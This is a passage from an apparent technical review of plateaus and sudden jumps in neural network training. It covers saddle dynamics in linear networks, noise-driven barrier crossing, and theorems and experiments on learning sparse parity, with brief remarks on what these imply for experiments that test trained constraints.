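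In linear self-attention (attention without the step that turns its scores into proportions), the separation is between units. Each unit's contribution is quadratic in its internal weights, so growth accelerates more strongly as the weights get larger. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). A unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at t = 99, when a unit that started at 0.005 has reached only 0.0099. Small differences in the starting weights therefore cause one unit to grow large while the rest stay near zero.

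The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

| | Separation between directions | Separation between units |
|---|---|---|
| Typical network | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
| Source of the separation | Unequal singular values in the data | Unequal starting weights |
| Weights after the first jump | All units share one direction | One large unit, the rest near zero |
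| Effect of adding units | Almost none | Shorter plateaus |
| Effect of equal singular values | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but still several |
| Effect of larger starting weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

Extra units shorten the plateaus in self-attention because more random draws leave smaller gaps between neighbouring starting values. In the equation above, a second unit that starts at 0.009 instead of 0.005 has already reached 0.083 at t = 99, so its jump follows sooner.

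The theory also predicts that some networks will not learn in stages. With tanh units, which are almost linear for small inputs, the weights align in one direction early in training, as in a linear network. But aligned weights do not form an invariant manifold for tanh units, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle. This suggests that the close match Saxe and colleagues found between a tanh network and the logistic curves was a feature of their task, as they suspected. A linear network with a single output cannot learn in several stages either, because one hidden unit is enough to fit any target.

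In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance. When the rank was lower than the task required, the loss fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus and jumps. When the rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no plateau, and the network still found a low-rank solution. The second kind of run might be a better control than one with large random weights, which tends to end in a different type of solution. However, the weights would still travel a different distance.

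The theorems about saddles and manifolds still hold for deeper networks, but the account of how training moves between them is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues expect the cause of separation in each layer to depend on whether a unit's contribution is linear or quadratic in its own weights. Nobody knows whether their list of saddles is complete. If it were, the network at every plateau would be computing something that a narrower network could compute.

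### Leaving the first saddle in deep ReLU networks

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analyzed only the first escape, from the saddle at zero. They proved that along the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one and barely use their nonlinearity. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value of the weight matrix exceeds the second-largest by a factor that grows as ℓ^(1/4).

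This constraint is weak at ordinary depths because of the fourth root. The theorem bounds the share of the sum of a layer's squared singular values that comes from all but the largest, and the bound drops below 100% only in layers deeper than 81c², where c is a constant that depends on the data and the escape speed. If c is 1, the theorem does not constrain the weight matrices of the first 81 layers.

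The early layers can behave differently, and a tighter bound would not entirely remove the difference. Bantzis and colleagues built a small dataset for which the fastest escape has a first layer of rank two followed by layers of rank one, whereas every layer of a linear network would have rank one at this stage. They conjecture that later jumps raise the "bottleneck rank", which is the smallest number of intermediate values through which the network's function can pass. The theorem describes the fastest escape direction but does not show that training always finds it.

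### Accuracy that falls during the plateau

These results are about the loss, but accuracy can follow a very different course. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, October 2026) reports that classifiers with very small starting weights often become accurate early, get worse, and recover much later. The rise and most of the fall happen while the loss is flat, and accuracy is usually lowest around when the loss starts to drop. This pattern appeared in linear networks, in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, and in a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs.

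The example target shows how this can happen. If we treat its two outputs as scores for two classes, the input (1, 0) belongs to the first class and (0, 1) to the second. A network classifies an input correctly whenever the correct class has the higher score, however small both scores are. At the start, training adds a tiny multiple of the whole target to what the random weights compute. In a wide network the random part largely averages out, so the scores for (1, 0) are roughly in the ratio 2 to 1, and the network classifies it correctly.

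The sum mode then outgrows the difference mode. The sum mode contributes equally to both scores, so it doesn't help tell the classes apart. With two layers and tiny starting weights, the average gap between the scores shrinks from a third of their total to less than 2% by t = 1. Random differences left over from the starting weights can then determine which score is higher. Accuracy recovers only when the network learns the difference mode.

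Gusev and colleagues proved an extreme version for two-layer linear networks that learn a random table, in which each input symbol has a randomly chosen output symbol. Several inputs may share an output, and outputs shared by more inputs have stronger modes. In the limit of small starting weights, followed by the limit of a large table and network, accuracy rises to 100% during training, falls to 0 and, if the network is wide enough, returns to 100% and stays there. If every input has its own output, all the modes are equally strong and accuracy never falls.

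With three or more layers, the proof for random starting weights covers the rise and the fall but not the recovery. It relies on Jacot and colleagues' theorem about the first escape, so it has the same probability of one half for networks with more than three layers. The theory also does not explain why accuracy falls in deeper networks when all the modes are equally strong.

This matters for any test of a trained constraint. If the test counts how often the network's highest-scoring output obeys the rule, the count could fall sharply just before the jump and recover afterwards because one mode temporarily dominated the others. A researcher who checked only around the jump might conclude that the new ability had broken the constraint. Recording the gap between the scores as well as the highest-scoring output would help to catch this mistake, as would continuing the run until every mode is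 complete.

### Noise that pushes a network over a barrier

In all the cases so far, a plateau ends because the weights have been growing. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a plateau that could end by chance. They trained linear networks with L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. For a balanced network with L layers, one mode of strength w and singular value s then contributes

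½(s − w)² + (Lλ/2)w^(2/L),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With three or more layers, the penalty rises so steeply near w = 0 that learning a little of the mode costs more than it gains. Zero becomes a local minimum instead of a saddle, with a barrier between it and the learned state. Gradient descent without noise would stay there forever. With two layers there is no such barrier, because the penalty and the gain are both proportional to w when w is small.

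Batch noise might eventually carry the network across the barrier. A theory from chemical physics predicts that the logarithm of the average time this takes is proportional to the barrier's height divided by the noise strength. For gradient descent, the noise strength is roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size.

To test this, Ersoy and Wiesner trapped three-layer networks on a plateau by training them under a penalty so strong that one of two modes vanished, then weakening the penalty and continuing. The networks stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data before they abruptly learned the missing mode. Networks that had lost both modes took more than 10,000. Ersoy and Wiesner also varied the learning rate while keeping the batch size at 64. Across five learning rates, with 50 runs at each, the logarithm of the waiting time was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning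 rate (R² = 0.991).

This kind of jump can happen without any hidden progress beforehand. While the network is trapped, the gradient pushes the missing mode back towards zero, so the mode's strength fluctuates without growing. In the standard theory, the chance of escaping in the next hundred steps is the same however long the network has been trapped. A researcher could estimate the average wait, but could not use a progress measure to predict the time of a particular jump far in advance.

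It is doubtful that this explains many real plateaus. Networks that started from ordinary random weights learned both modes in about 10 passes, so the long delays depended on the deliberate trapping. The size of the penalty is also unclear, because it is 0.32 in the paper's text and 0.03 in a figure caption. At 0.32, the formula above gives the weaker mode a loss of about 0.34 when learned and 0.32 when absent, so minimizing the loss would not favor the learned state. At 0.03, the learned state has a much lower loss.

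A more basic difficulty is that batch noise may be unable to start the escape. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that the noise in deep linear networks does not cause jumps from lower to higher rank. The reason may be that the low-rank manifolds are invariant for any dataset, and therefore for every batch, so a noisy step cannot take a linear network off a manifold if it is exactly on it. The noise formula for a single mode is consistent with this, since the noise is zero when the mode's strength is zero. An escape would have to begin from small weights left in the missing mode, and the time it takes could depend on how far those weights had decayed.

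### Telling the two mechanisms apart

A slow escape from a saddle and a chance crossing of a barrier can look the same on a loss curve. The following measurements should distinguish them. Most start from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during the plateau.

| Measurement | Escape from a saddle | Crossing a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the checkpoint with the full dataset in every step, so there is no batch noise | The jump still comes | The jump never comes |
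| Continue many times with different random batches | Jump times cluster | Jump times scatter widely, with a spread about as large as their average |
| Track the logarithm of the missing mode's strength | It rises steadily | It fluctuates with no lasting trend |
| Increase the batch size at a fixed learning rate | The wait changes modestly | The wait grows exponentially |

The first measurement is the most decisive if the run is long enough. Batch noise usually slows learning in linear networks without a penalty, so removing it should make the network escape a saddle earlier, if it changes the timing at all. Changing the learning rate is a poorer test than changing the batch size, because a lower learning rate makes every kind of plateau last for more steps.

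Local curvature is a less reliable way to tell a saddle from a minimum surrounded by a barrier. At a minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction that changes it. At a saddle, the loss often curves downwards in some direction, but at the first saddle of a linear network with three or more layers, the curvature is zero in every direction. A researcher who looked only for downward curvature there would miss the directions that lower the loss.

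Experimenters can avoid barriers in deep linear networks by leaving out the penalty. The checkpoint tests are worth running before concluding that a nonlinear network is making hidden progress during a plateau.

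## Theorems on learning sparse parity

Researchers have proved that gradient descent can learn sparse parity, a nonlinear task. For one kind of network, they have also proved that accuracy must stay near chance for most of the run. This plateau can occur even when the weights start at ordinary size, unlike the plateaus in deep linear networks, which come from tiny initial weights. Learning sparse parity is slow because the many irrelevant inputs make it hard to detect the few that matter.

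In sparse parity (n, k), the input is a string of n random entries, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The answer is +1 if an even number of those k entries are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner does not know which k entries are relevant, and finding them is the hard part.

### Why a partly correct guess earns no credit

Suppose there are four entries and the answer is x₁x₂. A learner that guesses x₁x₃ has found one of the two relevant entries. Both products contain x₁, so the guess is right exactly when x₂ = x₃. This holds for 8 of the 16 possible strings, so the guess is right half the time.

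The guess x₃x₄, which contains no relevant entries, is also right for 8 of the 16 strings. Of the six possible pairs, only x₁x₂ does better than chance, and it is right for all 16.

The same holds for any n and k. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. A learner that tests guesses by their accuracy therefore cannot tell whether a wrong guess includes most of the correct bits or none of them.

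### Few examples, many queries

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses sparse parity as a test case because a small number of examples determines the answer, but finding it seems to take a lot of computation. With n = 50 entries, of which k = 3 are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant entries. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 25 examples the expected number left is below 0.001. In general, roughly k log n examples are enough, but a learner that checks every possible set against them has to check about nᵏ sets.

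Researchers can use the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, to prove that a large class of algorithms cannot do much better. A learner in this model chooses a function of the input and the answer that takes values between −1 and 1. It then receives the function's average over all the data, with an error of up to τ, but has no access to individual examples.

Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of a function's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with any one query. The oracle (the source of the averages) may return the same value for all the others, so the query cannot distinguish between them. With τ = 0.1, a query rules out at most 100 of the 19,600 sets, and a learner needs almost 200 queries. In general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least of order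 nᵏ.

Gradient descent fits this model fairly well because each component of the gradient is the average of a function of the input and the answer, which a batch of B examples estimates with an error of about 1/√B. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) applies the bound to training. The relevant quantity is the number of weights times the number of steps, divided by τ² and by the probability of success. If this is at most half the number of possible sets, the noise can completely hide at least one parity from the network.

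This result describes growth, and it rules out very little on small tasks. With 50 entries and k = 3, half the number of sets is 9,800. A network with 100 weights and τ = 0.1 exceeds that in a single step.

The best-known exception to the query bound is Gaussian elimination, a method for solving simultaneous linear equations. Suppose the string (−1, +1, −1, +1) has the answer −1. Then an odd number of the −1 entries, x₁ and x₃, must be relevant, which is a linear equation modulo 2. About n such equations are enough to find the relevant entries in time polynomial in n, for any k.

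Elimination works because it uses each example exactly instead of averaging over many, but a single wrong answer can spoil the solution. When even a small share of the answers are wrong, computer scientists believe that the number of steps needed grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this. The query bound also doesn't cover every way of training a network. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which specially built networks learn parities efficiently from small batches.

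### The Fourier gap

The bound does not explain how an ordinary network finds the relevant entries. Barak and colleagues showed that the first gradient already contains the information about which entries are relevant, if the gradient estimate is precise enough.

Their simplest case is one ReLU neuron with every weight equal to 1, so that its input is the sum of the entries. The loss is the correlation loss, which is minus the answer y times the output. When n is odd the sum is never zero, and the population gradient (the gradient averaged over all possible strings) for the weight on entry i is

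−E[y · xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ > 0)],

where E stands for the average and the last factor is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is not.

If entry i is relevant, y already contains xᵢ, and multiplying by xᵢ again cancels it, leaving a product of k − 1 entries. If entry i is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a product of k + 1 entries. The size of the gradient therefore depends on how strongly a majority vote of all the entries correlates with y · xᵢ, and this correlation is stronger when the product has k − 1 entries.

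We can count the case n = 5, k = 2 by hand. Suppose the correct label is x₁x₂. The gradient for the relevant entry x₁ depends on x₂, and the gradient for the irrelevant entry x₃ depends on x₁x₂x₃. Sixteen of the 32 input strings have a positive sum.

| Entries equal to −1 | Strings | Total of x₂ | Total of x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| All with a positive sum | 16 | 6 | −2 |

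Dividing by 32 gives 6/32 = 3/16 for the relevant entry and −2/32 = −1/16 for the irrelevant one. A gradient descent step with learning rate η raises each of the two relevant weights by 3η/16 and lowers each of the three irrelevant weights by η/16.

The difference in size, here 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8, is the Fourier gap. The name comes from Fourier analysis of functions on strings of plus and minus ones, in which parities take the place of sine waves. Barak and colleagues proved that if a learner estimates every component of the gradient with an error below half the gap (1/16 in the example), the k largest components belong to the relevant entries.

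For even k and odd n, the relevant gradient is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the irrelevant one. As n grows, this ratio increases but both gradients shrink. With n = 101, the relevant and irrelevant gradients are about 0.04 and 0.0004 for k = 2, and about 0.0004 and 0.00001 for k = 4.

In general, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). The error of an average falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, so resolving a gap γ takes about 1/γ² examples, which is of order nᵏ⁻¹ up to logarithmic factors. For 101 entries, 1/γ² is about 640 when k = 2 and 6.6 million when k = 4. The nᵏ⁻¹ scaling is close to the limit for statistical queries, because each example contributes to the gradients of n weights at once.

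The derivation fails for odd k when n is odd. Flipping the sign of every entry reverses a majority vote but leaves a product of two or four entries unchanged, so the vote is uncorrelated with such products and both gradients are zero. A large enough bias breaks this symmetry by moving the neuron's threshold away from zero.

Giving each weight a random sign instead of +1 changes the signs of the gradients but not their sizes, so the gap remains. For weights drawn from a continuous distribution, a proof would need a lower bound on the correlation between weighted votes and short products. Barak and colleagues left that as an open problem.

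### What the convergence theorems require

One neuron can reveal the relevant entries but cannot compute their product. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the product when trained with the hinge loss, which is zero once an output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The number of hidden neurons it needs grows roughly as 2ᵏ but hardly depends on n. With that many neurons, the expected loss falls below any chosen level in a number of steps polynomial in n.

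The proof uses a rather artificial training schedule. In the first step, weight decay erases the starting weights, so only the gradient remains in the first layer. The weights on relevant entries then have about the same size in every neuron, and the other weights are close to zero. Training then freezes the first layer and adjusts only the output weights, which is an easy problem with no bad local minima. The network is wide enough that, by chance, enough neurons start with suitable signs and biases.

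The experiments that Barak and colleagues ran, which the next section covers, succeeded under much looser conditions.

| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | All +1 or −1, in pairs of neurons that cancel each other's output | Uniform and Gaussian weights also work |
| Batch size | Of order nᵏ | 1 to 1,024 |
| Task | k even; n odd and at least of order k⁴ | k = 2, 3 and 4; n = 10, 20 and 30 |
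| Training | One step on the first layer, then the output weights only | Both layers together |

The difference in batch size is enormous. For n = 31 and k = 4, nᵏ is more than 900,000 examples for every step.

The starting weights matter more for large k. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that the squared correlation between the on-off pattern of a neuron with Gaussian weights and a parity of k entries averages less than 6e^(−k/4). They concluded that gradient descent with added Gaussian noise fails on any sufficiently large parity, even one fixed in advance, because the gradients are so small that the weights drift almost at random. Statistical query bounds cannot show this because they only prove that some parity is hard for each algorithm.

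Abbe and colleagues found that a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity of all n entries in a polynomial number of steps if its starting weights are ±1, but does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps if they are Gaussian. The first result still holds when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most order 1/n is added to the ±1 weights. The largest standard deviation for which it holds is unknown.

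These results don't contradict the experiments with Gaussian weights, because those experiments used k of at most 4. The bound from Shoshani and Shamir is weaker than the trivial limit of 1/4 until k reaches 13, and with noise of standard deviation 1, their failure theorem applies only to parities of more than 600 entries. Anyone who wanted a host network with a large k would have to choose the starting weights much more carefully.

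Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of examples needed in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*. By their count, the theorem from Barak and colleagues needs about nᵏ⁺¹ examples in total. Their own theorem needs about nᵏ⁻¹, which matches the statistical query lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It also covers odd k.

The method is sign gradient descent, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the downhill direction and ignores gradients below a threshold. Each neuron raises its weighted sum to the power k. On the population gradient, weight decay shrinks irrelevant weights by a constant factor per step. The relevant weights keep their starting values in neurons whose starting signs suit the task, and decay in the rest. After a number of steps proportional to k log n, all weights are close to zero except the relevant weights of the suitable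 neurons. The theorem still requires starting weights of ±1 and batches of about nᵏ⁻¹ examples.

The two convergence theorems show that a network can learn sparse parity, but they don't explain the plateau, because they assume batches so large that the relevant entries stand out from the first step and the loss starts to fall almost immediately.

### A network whose error must have a plateau

To study the plateau, Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the n entries into k blocks of equal size, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums. Each block must contain exactly one relevant entry. For n = 30 and k = 3, 1,000 of the 4,060 possible sets of relevant entries meet this condition.

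With the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, so those weights never move. The gradient for a relevant weight is minus the product of the other relevant weights. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal, and very small steps give

dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 3 this is dw/dt = w², whose solution w = 1/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. The three-weight linear network has the same equation with an extra factor for the remaining error. That factor is absent here because the correlation loss has no target at which growth should stop. As in that network, 1/w falls at a constant rate throughout the plateau and is a perfect progress measure.

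To see why accuracy lags behind, suppose that each block has 101 entries. The sum for a block is w times the relevant entry plus the total of 100 irrelevant ones, which is typically about 10 in size. While w is well below 10, the irrelevant entries usually decide the sign of the sum. If q is the probability that their total is smaller in size than w, the error rate of the whole network is

½ − ½q³.

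The cube keeps the error near 50% for even longer, because all three blocks must carry some signal before their product does. For the error to fall to 49%, q³ must reach 0.02, so q must be about 0.27. If we treat the irrelevant total as normally distributed, this happens at w ≈ 3.5, or t ≈ 0.71, when the relevant weights have already more than tripled.

The following table extends the calculation. Times are shares of the time at which w becomes infinite.

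| Error rate | Weight, 101 entries per block | Time | Weight, 10,001 entries per block | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 3.5 | 71% | 35 | 97.1% |
| 25% | 12.6 | 92% | 126 | 99.2% |
| 1% | 27 | 96% | 271 | 99.6% |

The 71% figure is slightly too low if every irrelevant weight is exactly 1. The sum of 100 entries of ±1 is always even, so the true error rate falls in steps and first drops below 49% when w reaches 4, at 75% of the time. With 10,001 entries per block, the steps are too small to change the result, and both methods give 97%.

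The plateau theorem generalizes this. For k ≥ 3 and blocks of m entries, the share of training that remains after the error first reaches 49% is at most of order m^(1 − k/2). For k = 3 the bound is of order 1/√m, and in the table a hundredfold increase in m cuts the remaining share tenfold, from 29% to 2.9%. For k = 4 it is of order 1/m, and with blocks of 101 entries about 4% of training remains. An experimenter can therefore sharpen the jump by adding irrelevant entries or increasing k, without making the starting weights smaller.

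The result concerns the error rate, although Barak and colleagues describe it as a loss plateau. In this network, the jump is in accuracy. The average correlation loss is −w³, which falls from −1 at the start to −8 at t = 0.5 and about −42 at t = 0.71. This fall would be hard to notice on a batch, because single outputs are around 1,000 in size and the average over 1,000 examples still fluctuates by about 32.

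The theorem also assumes that the product of the relevant starting weights is positive, which is true for half of all random starts. If every weight starts at ±1 and the product is negative, then under the same equations with k = 3 the relevant weights shrink towards zero as 1/(1 + t), and without batch noise the network never learns. If the starting weights are Gaussian, the smallest relevant weight changes sign, which makes the product positive, and growth begins.

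Another theorem covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent with any batch size, even a single example. With a suitable learning rate schedule and a positive starting product, the error falls below any chosen level within on the order of m²ᵏ⁻¹ steps, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is very loose. For n = 30 and k = 3, the formula in the proof gives more than 17 million steps, while the networks in the experiments needed at most 100,000.

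### Trading width for precision

A wider network can learn from a less precise gradient. Edelman and colleagues showed this with neurons that each start with nonzero weights on only s randomly chosen entries. If those include all k relevant entries, the neuron has a much larger Fourier gap, and finding the relevant entries takes about sᵏ⁻¹ examples instead of nᵏ⁻¹. For n = 100, k = 4 and s = 10, that is on the order of 1,000 examples instead of 1,000,000. However, only about one neuron in 19,000 starts with nonzero weights on all four relevant entries, so the network has to be very wide.

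In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (October 2026), Singh, De Llanza and Buckley proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on this trade-off. They measure a network by its effective width, the smallest number of functions whose combinations approximate every neuron's output to a given accuracy. For example, a thousand copies of one neuron have an effective width of 1.

In this model, the learner receives each component of the gradient with an error of up to τ, which an adversary may choose. The first layer cannot change if all the feedback is zero. The learner may otherwise use the feedback in any way, so the bounds cover many training methods.

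The lower bound holds because the same weights determine a neuron's output and its gradient. If the outputs have effective width R, the functions that the gradient can measure lie close to a space of about n²R dimensions. By the query argument, each dimension can reveal at most about 1/τ² parities. To reveal all of the roughly nᵏ parities, R must be at least of order nᵏ⁻²τ². If R is smaller, at least two parities are consistent with zero feedback, and the network stays where it started.

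The bound can be tighter for parities. Changing a weight's sign does not change the size of any gradient that carries information about the parity, so Singh and colleagues also measured effective width after replacing every weight with its absolute value. This unsigned width must be at least of order nᵏ⁻¹τ².

They then constructed networks that nearly achieve this. Each neuron takes a pool of s entries as input, and the pools overlap so that, for each relevant entry, some pool contains the other k − 1 relevant entries. Small pools give strong signals, but about (n/s)ᵏ⁻¹ log n of them are needed. One round of gradient feedback then identifies all the relevant entries. The upper and lower bounds on unsigned width agree up to logarithmic factors.

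For n = 100 and k = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, a few neurons are enough if τ is 0.01, but the network needs an unsigned width of about 100 if τ is 0.1. Once the relevant entries are identified, a network can represent the parity with a number of neurons proportional to k, regardless of n, so learning the parity can require a much wider network than representing it.

If averaging over N examples gives a precision of τ ≈ 1/√N, the bounds imply that N times the unsigned width must be about nᵏ⁻¹. This would account for long plateaus in narrow networks, which must average over many steps before the target is detectable. But the averaging argument is exact only while the weights are fixed. Singh and colleagues treat it as an approximation for early training, when the weights change slowly. They also conjecture, without proof, that the unsigned width is the relevant one in ordinary training.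 In principle, a network with carefully arranged signs could work with an effective width smaller by a factor of n.

Their experiments agree with the predicted scaling but cover a small range. For k = 3 and n = 5, 7, 9 and 11, they summed an estimate of the effective width over all the steps until the network succeeded, and the total grew roughly as n². The estimate is an upper bound on the true width and may be loose.

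In further runs with n = 10, increasing the effective width kept speeding up the fit to the training data, but beyond a certain point it stopped helping the network succeed on new data. Singh and colleagues suggest that the output weights of a wide network may fit the training examples before the first layer has found the relevant entries, leaving the first layer no error to learn from. Widening a host network to shorten its plateau could therefore bring back the memorisation that makes grokking hard to interpret, unless every training step uses fresh examples.

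## Training experiments on sparse parity

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small network on sparse parity, with fresh examples at every step and ordinary random starting weights. Almost all stayed near 50% accuracy for most of the run and then quickly reached 100%.

### The networks and tasks

Six of the 15 main designs were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons. Their activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, was either ReLU or the kth power. Eight designs used a single neuron with an activation function that rises and falls, such as a sine wave. The last was the PolyNet, which multiplies k weighted sums together, as the disjoint-PolyNet does, except that each sum can include every entry.

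One neuron can be enough because a parity depends only on the sum of the relevant entries. When k = 3, this sum is 3, 1, −1 or −3, and the corresponding parities are +1, −1, +1 and −1. A sine wave with the right period passes through all four points. The neuron still has to learn which entries to ignore.

The tasks had n = 10, 20 or 30 entries, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. Barak and colleagues also tried eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions. With 15 designs, these settings make 13,365 combinations. In every one, at least five of 25 runs at the best of four learning rates reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps.

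Five successes out of 25 is a low threshold, and an experiment on trained constraints would need a much higher success rate. With large enough batches, all 15 designs trained very reliably.

Three other designs met the same standard only with batches of at least 16 examples. Two had only k hidden neurons, the fewest that can represent the parity with those activation functions, and the third was a simplified transformer. The transformer also needed the Adam optimiser, because plain stochastic gradient descent worked on only a few of the smallest tasks.

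### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the idea that the network searches at random during the long plateau until it happens upon the relevant entries. If it did, there would be no hidden progress to measure before the sudden success.

In a million training runs, Barak and colleagues found none that finished far ahead of the median. If training were a random search, some runs would succeed almost immediately. For example, with n = 30 and k = 3, there are 4,060 possible sets of entries. If a learner guessed one set per step, half of all runs would need more than about 2,800 steps, but one in ten would finish within 430.

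They also trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights, with different random examples each time. The loss curves were very similar and the jumps came at nearly the same time, whereas changing the starting weights moved the jump considerably. A researcher can therefore find when the jump happens in one run, then restart from the same weights and expect it at about the same step.

Barak and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 3 million on tasks with k = 3 and n = 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs in each setting. Beyond a modest width, the typical training time stopped falling, and the main benefit of more neurons was that fewer runs took exceptionally long. If every neuron were searching independently, a thousand times as many neurons would find the answer about a thousand times sooner.

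This does not contradict the trade-off between width and examples that Edelman and colleagues proved. Their proof relies on neurons that start with nonzero weights on only a few input entries, whereas in an ordinary network every neuron receives every entry.

Training time also depended on k in a way that blind search through the weights cannot explain. On small tasks, the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, whereas searching all possible weight settings would take time exponential in n, even for small k. The power increased for larger n, so extrapolating from small tasks will underestimate how long larger ones take. Barak and colleagues suspect that the power increases because the weights change while evidence from successive gradients is still accumulating, so each gradient is computed for a slightly different network from the last.

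Finally, a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons learned a parity with n = 50 and k = 3 even when 49% of the training answers were wrong. This rules out the possibility that the network was using a disguised form of Gaussian elimination, which a single wrong answer can spoil. Adding wrong answers is also another way to lengthen the plateau. With 51% of the answers right and 49% wrong, the average gradient is 2% of its usual size, so measuring it as accurately takes about 2,500 times as many examples.

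### A progress measure that does not need the answer

The simplest way to see hidden progress in these networks is to plot the weights. Those on the relevant entries grow steadily throughout the plateau, and the loss begins to fall only when they are larger than all the others. But this requires knowing which entries are relevant. To avoid that requirement, Barak and colleagues proposed measuring the largest distance that any single weight has moved from its starting value.

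The argument relies on the Fourier gap, the difference in gradient size between relevant and irrelevant entries. If the average gradient stays roughly constant early in training, each weight follows a random walk with some drift. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps t, while the random part grows only as √t. The relevant weights drift fastest, so they eventually move further than the others.

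The ReLU neuron from the previous section shows how long this takes. With n = 101, k = 2 and one example per step, the average gradient is about 0.04 for a relevant weight, and the gradient from a single example has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The distances in the table are multiples of the learning rate, calculated as if the average gradient never changed.

| Steps | Drift of a relevant weight | Largest random movement among the 99 irrelevant weights |
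|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | about 19 |
| 1,000 | 40 | about 61 |
| 10,000 | 400 | about 190 |

The drift overtakes the noise after about 2,400 steps. Before that, the measure rises but contains almost no information about the answer, and a network trained on random answers would produce much the same curve. A researcher therefore needs to train such a network for comparison. Barak and colleagues did this and found that the measure clearly separated real learning from training on random answers while the loss was still flat.

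They did not use it to forecast when a jump would come, nor did they try to derive its course over time. The constant-gradient assumption is also only approximate. For a network with a single sinusoidal neuron, they computed the exact average gradient at each stage and found that the Fourier gap grew during training. The evidence for the relevant entries therefore gets stronger as the network learns, which should make the jump sharper than the random-walk picture implies.

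The measure may not work on other tasks. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tried a version of it on parity matching, in which the network receives two whole numbers and decides whether both are odd or both are even. The movement of the weights levelled off early in training, long before the network succeeded on new data. The measure has a theoretical basis for sparse parity, but a researcher using a different host network would have to test it again.

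### Whether the choice of metric creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement in language models look sudden. Accuracy on a parity task is also all-or-nothing, because the sign of the output alone determines whether each answer is right.

The objection is largely right about the disjoint-PolyNet, whose average correlation loss falls throughout its plateau in accuracy, but not about the networks in the experiments. For their published training curves, Barak and colleagues used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf) for an answer y and an output f, which changes continuously with the output. Its average is never less than 1 minus the average of yf, so it can fall below 1 only if the output is correlated with the answer. In these runs the loss had a plateau and a jump just as the accuracy did, so the scoring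 rule was not hiding a steady improvement in the output.

For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (a squared error for probabilities) all began to improve only after the general training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of a model to add numbers, each with a different random seed. The copies fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, even on a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves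 allowed that some could be genuine.

### Two designs without a plateau

The two widest networks with the kth-power activation, which had 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons, showed no plateau. Their error fell from the start in roughly a straight line, and it fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size.

Barak and colleagues left the cause for future work. It may be that these neurons compute something related to the answer from the start. If k = 3, a neuron cubes its weighted sum, and multiplying this out gives a term 6w₁w₂w₃ · x₁x₂x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the relevant entries and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. Each neuron's output therefore contains a little of the correct parity. With enough neurons, the output layer could combine these small contributions before the first layer had changed much.

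These designs could provide the control run that an alignment experiment needs. It would be better to use kth-power neurons in both runs and change only the width or the batch size than to compare a ReLU network with a kth-power network, because the kind of neuron could affect a trained constraint whether or not there is a jump.

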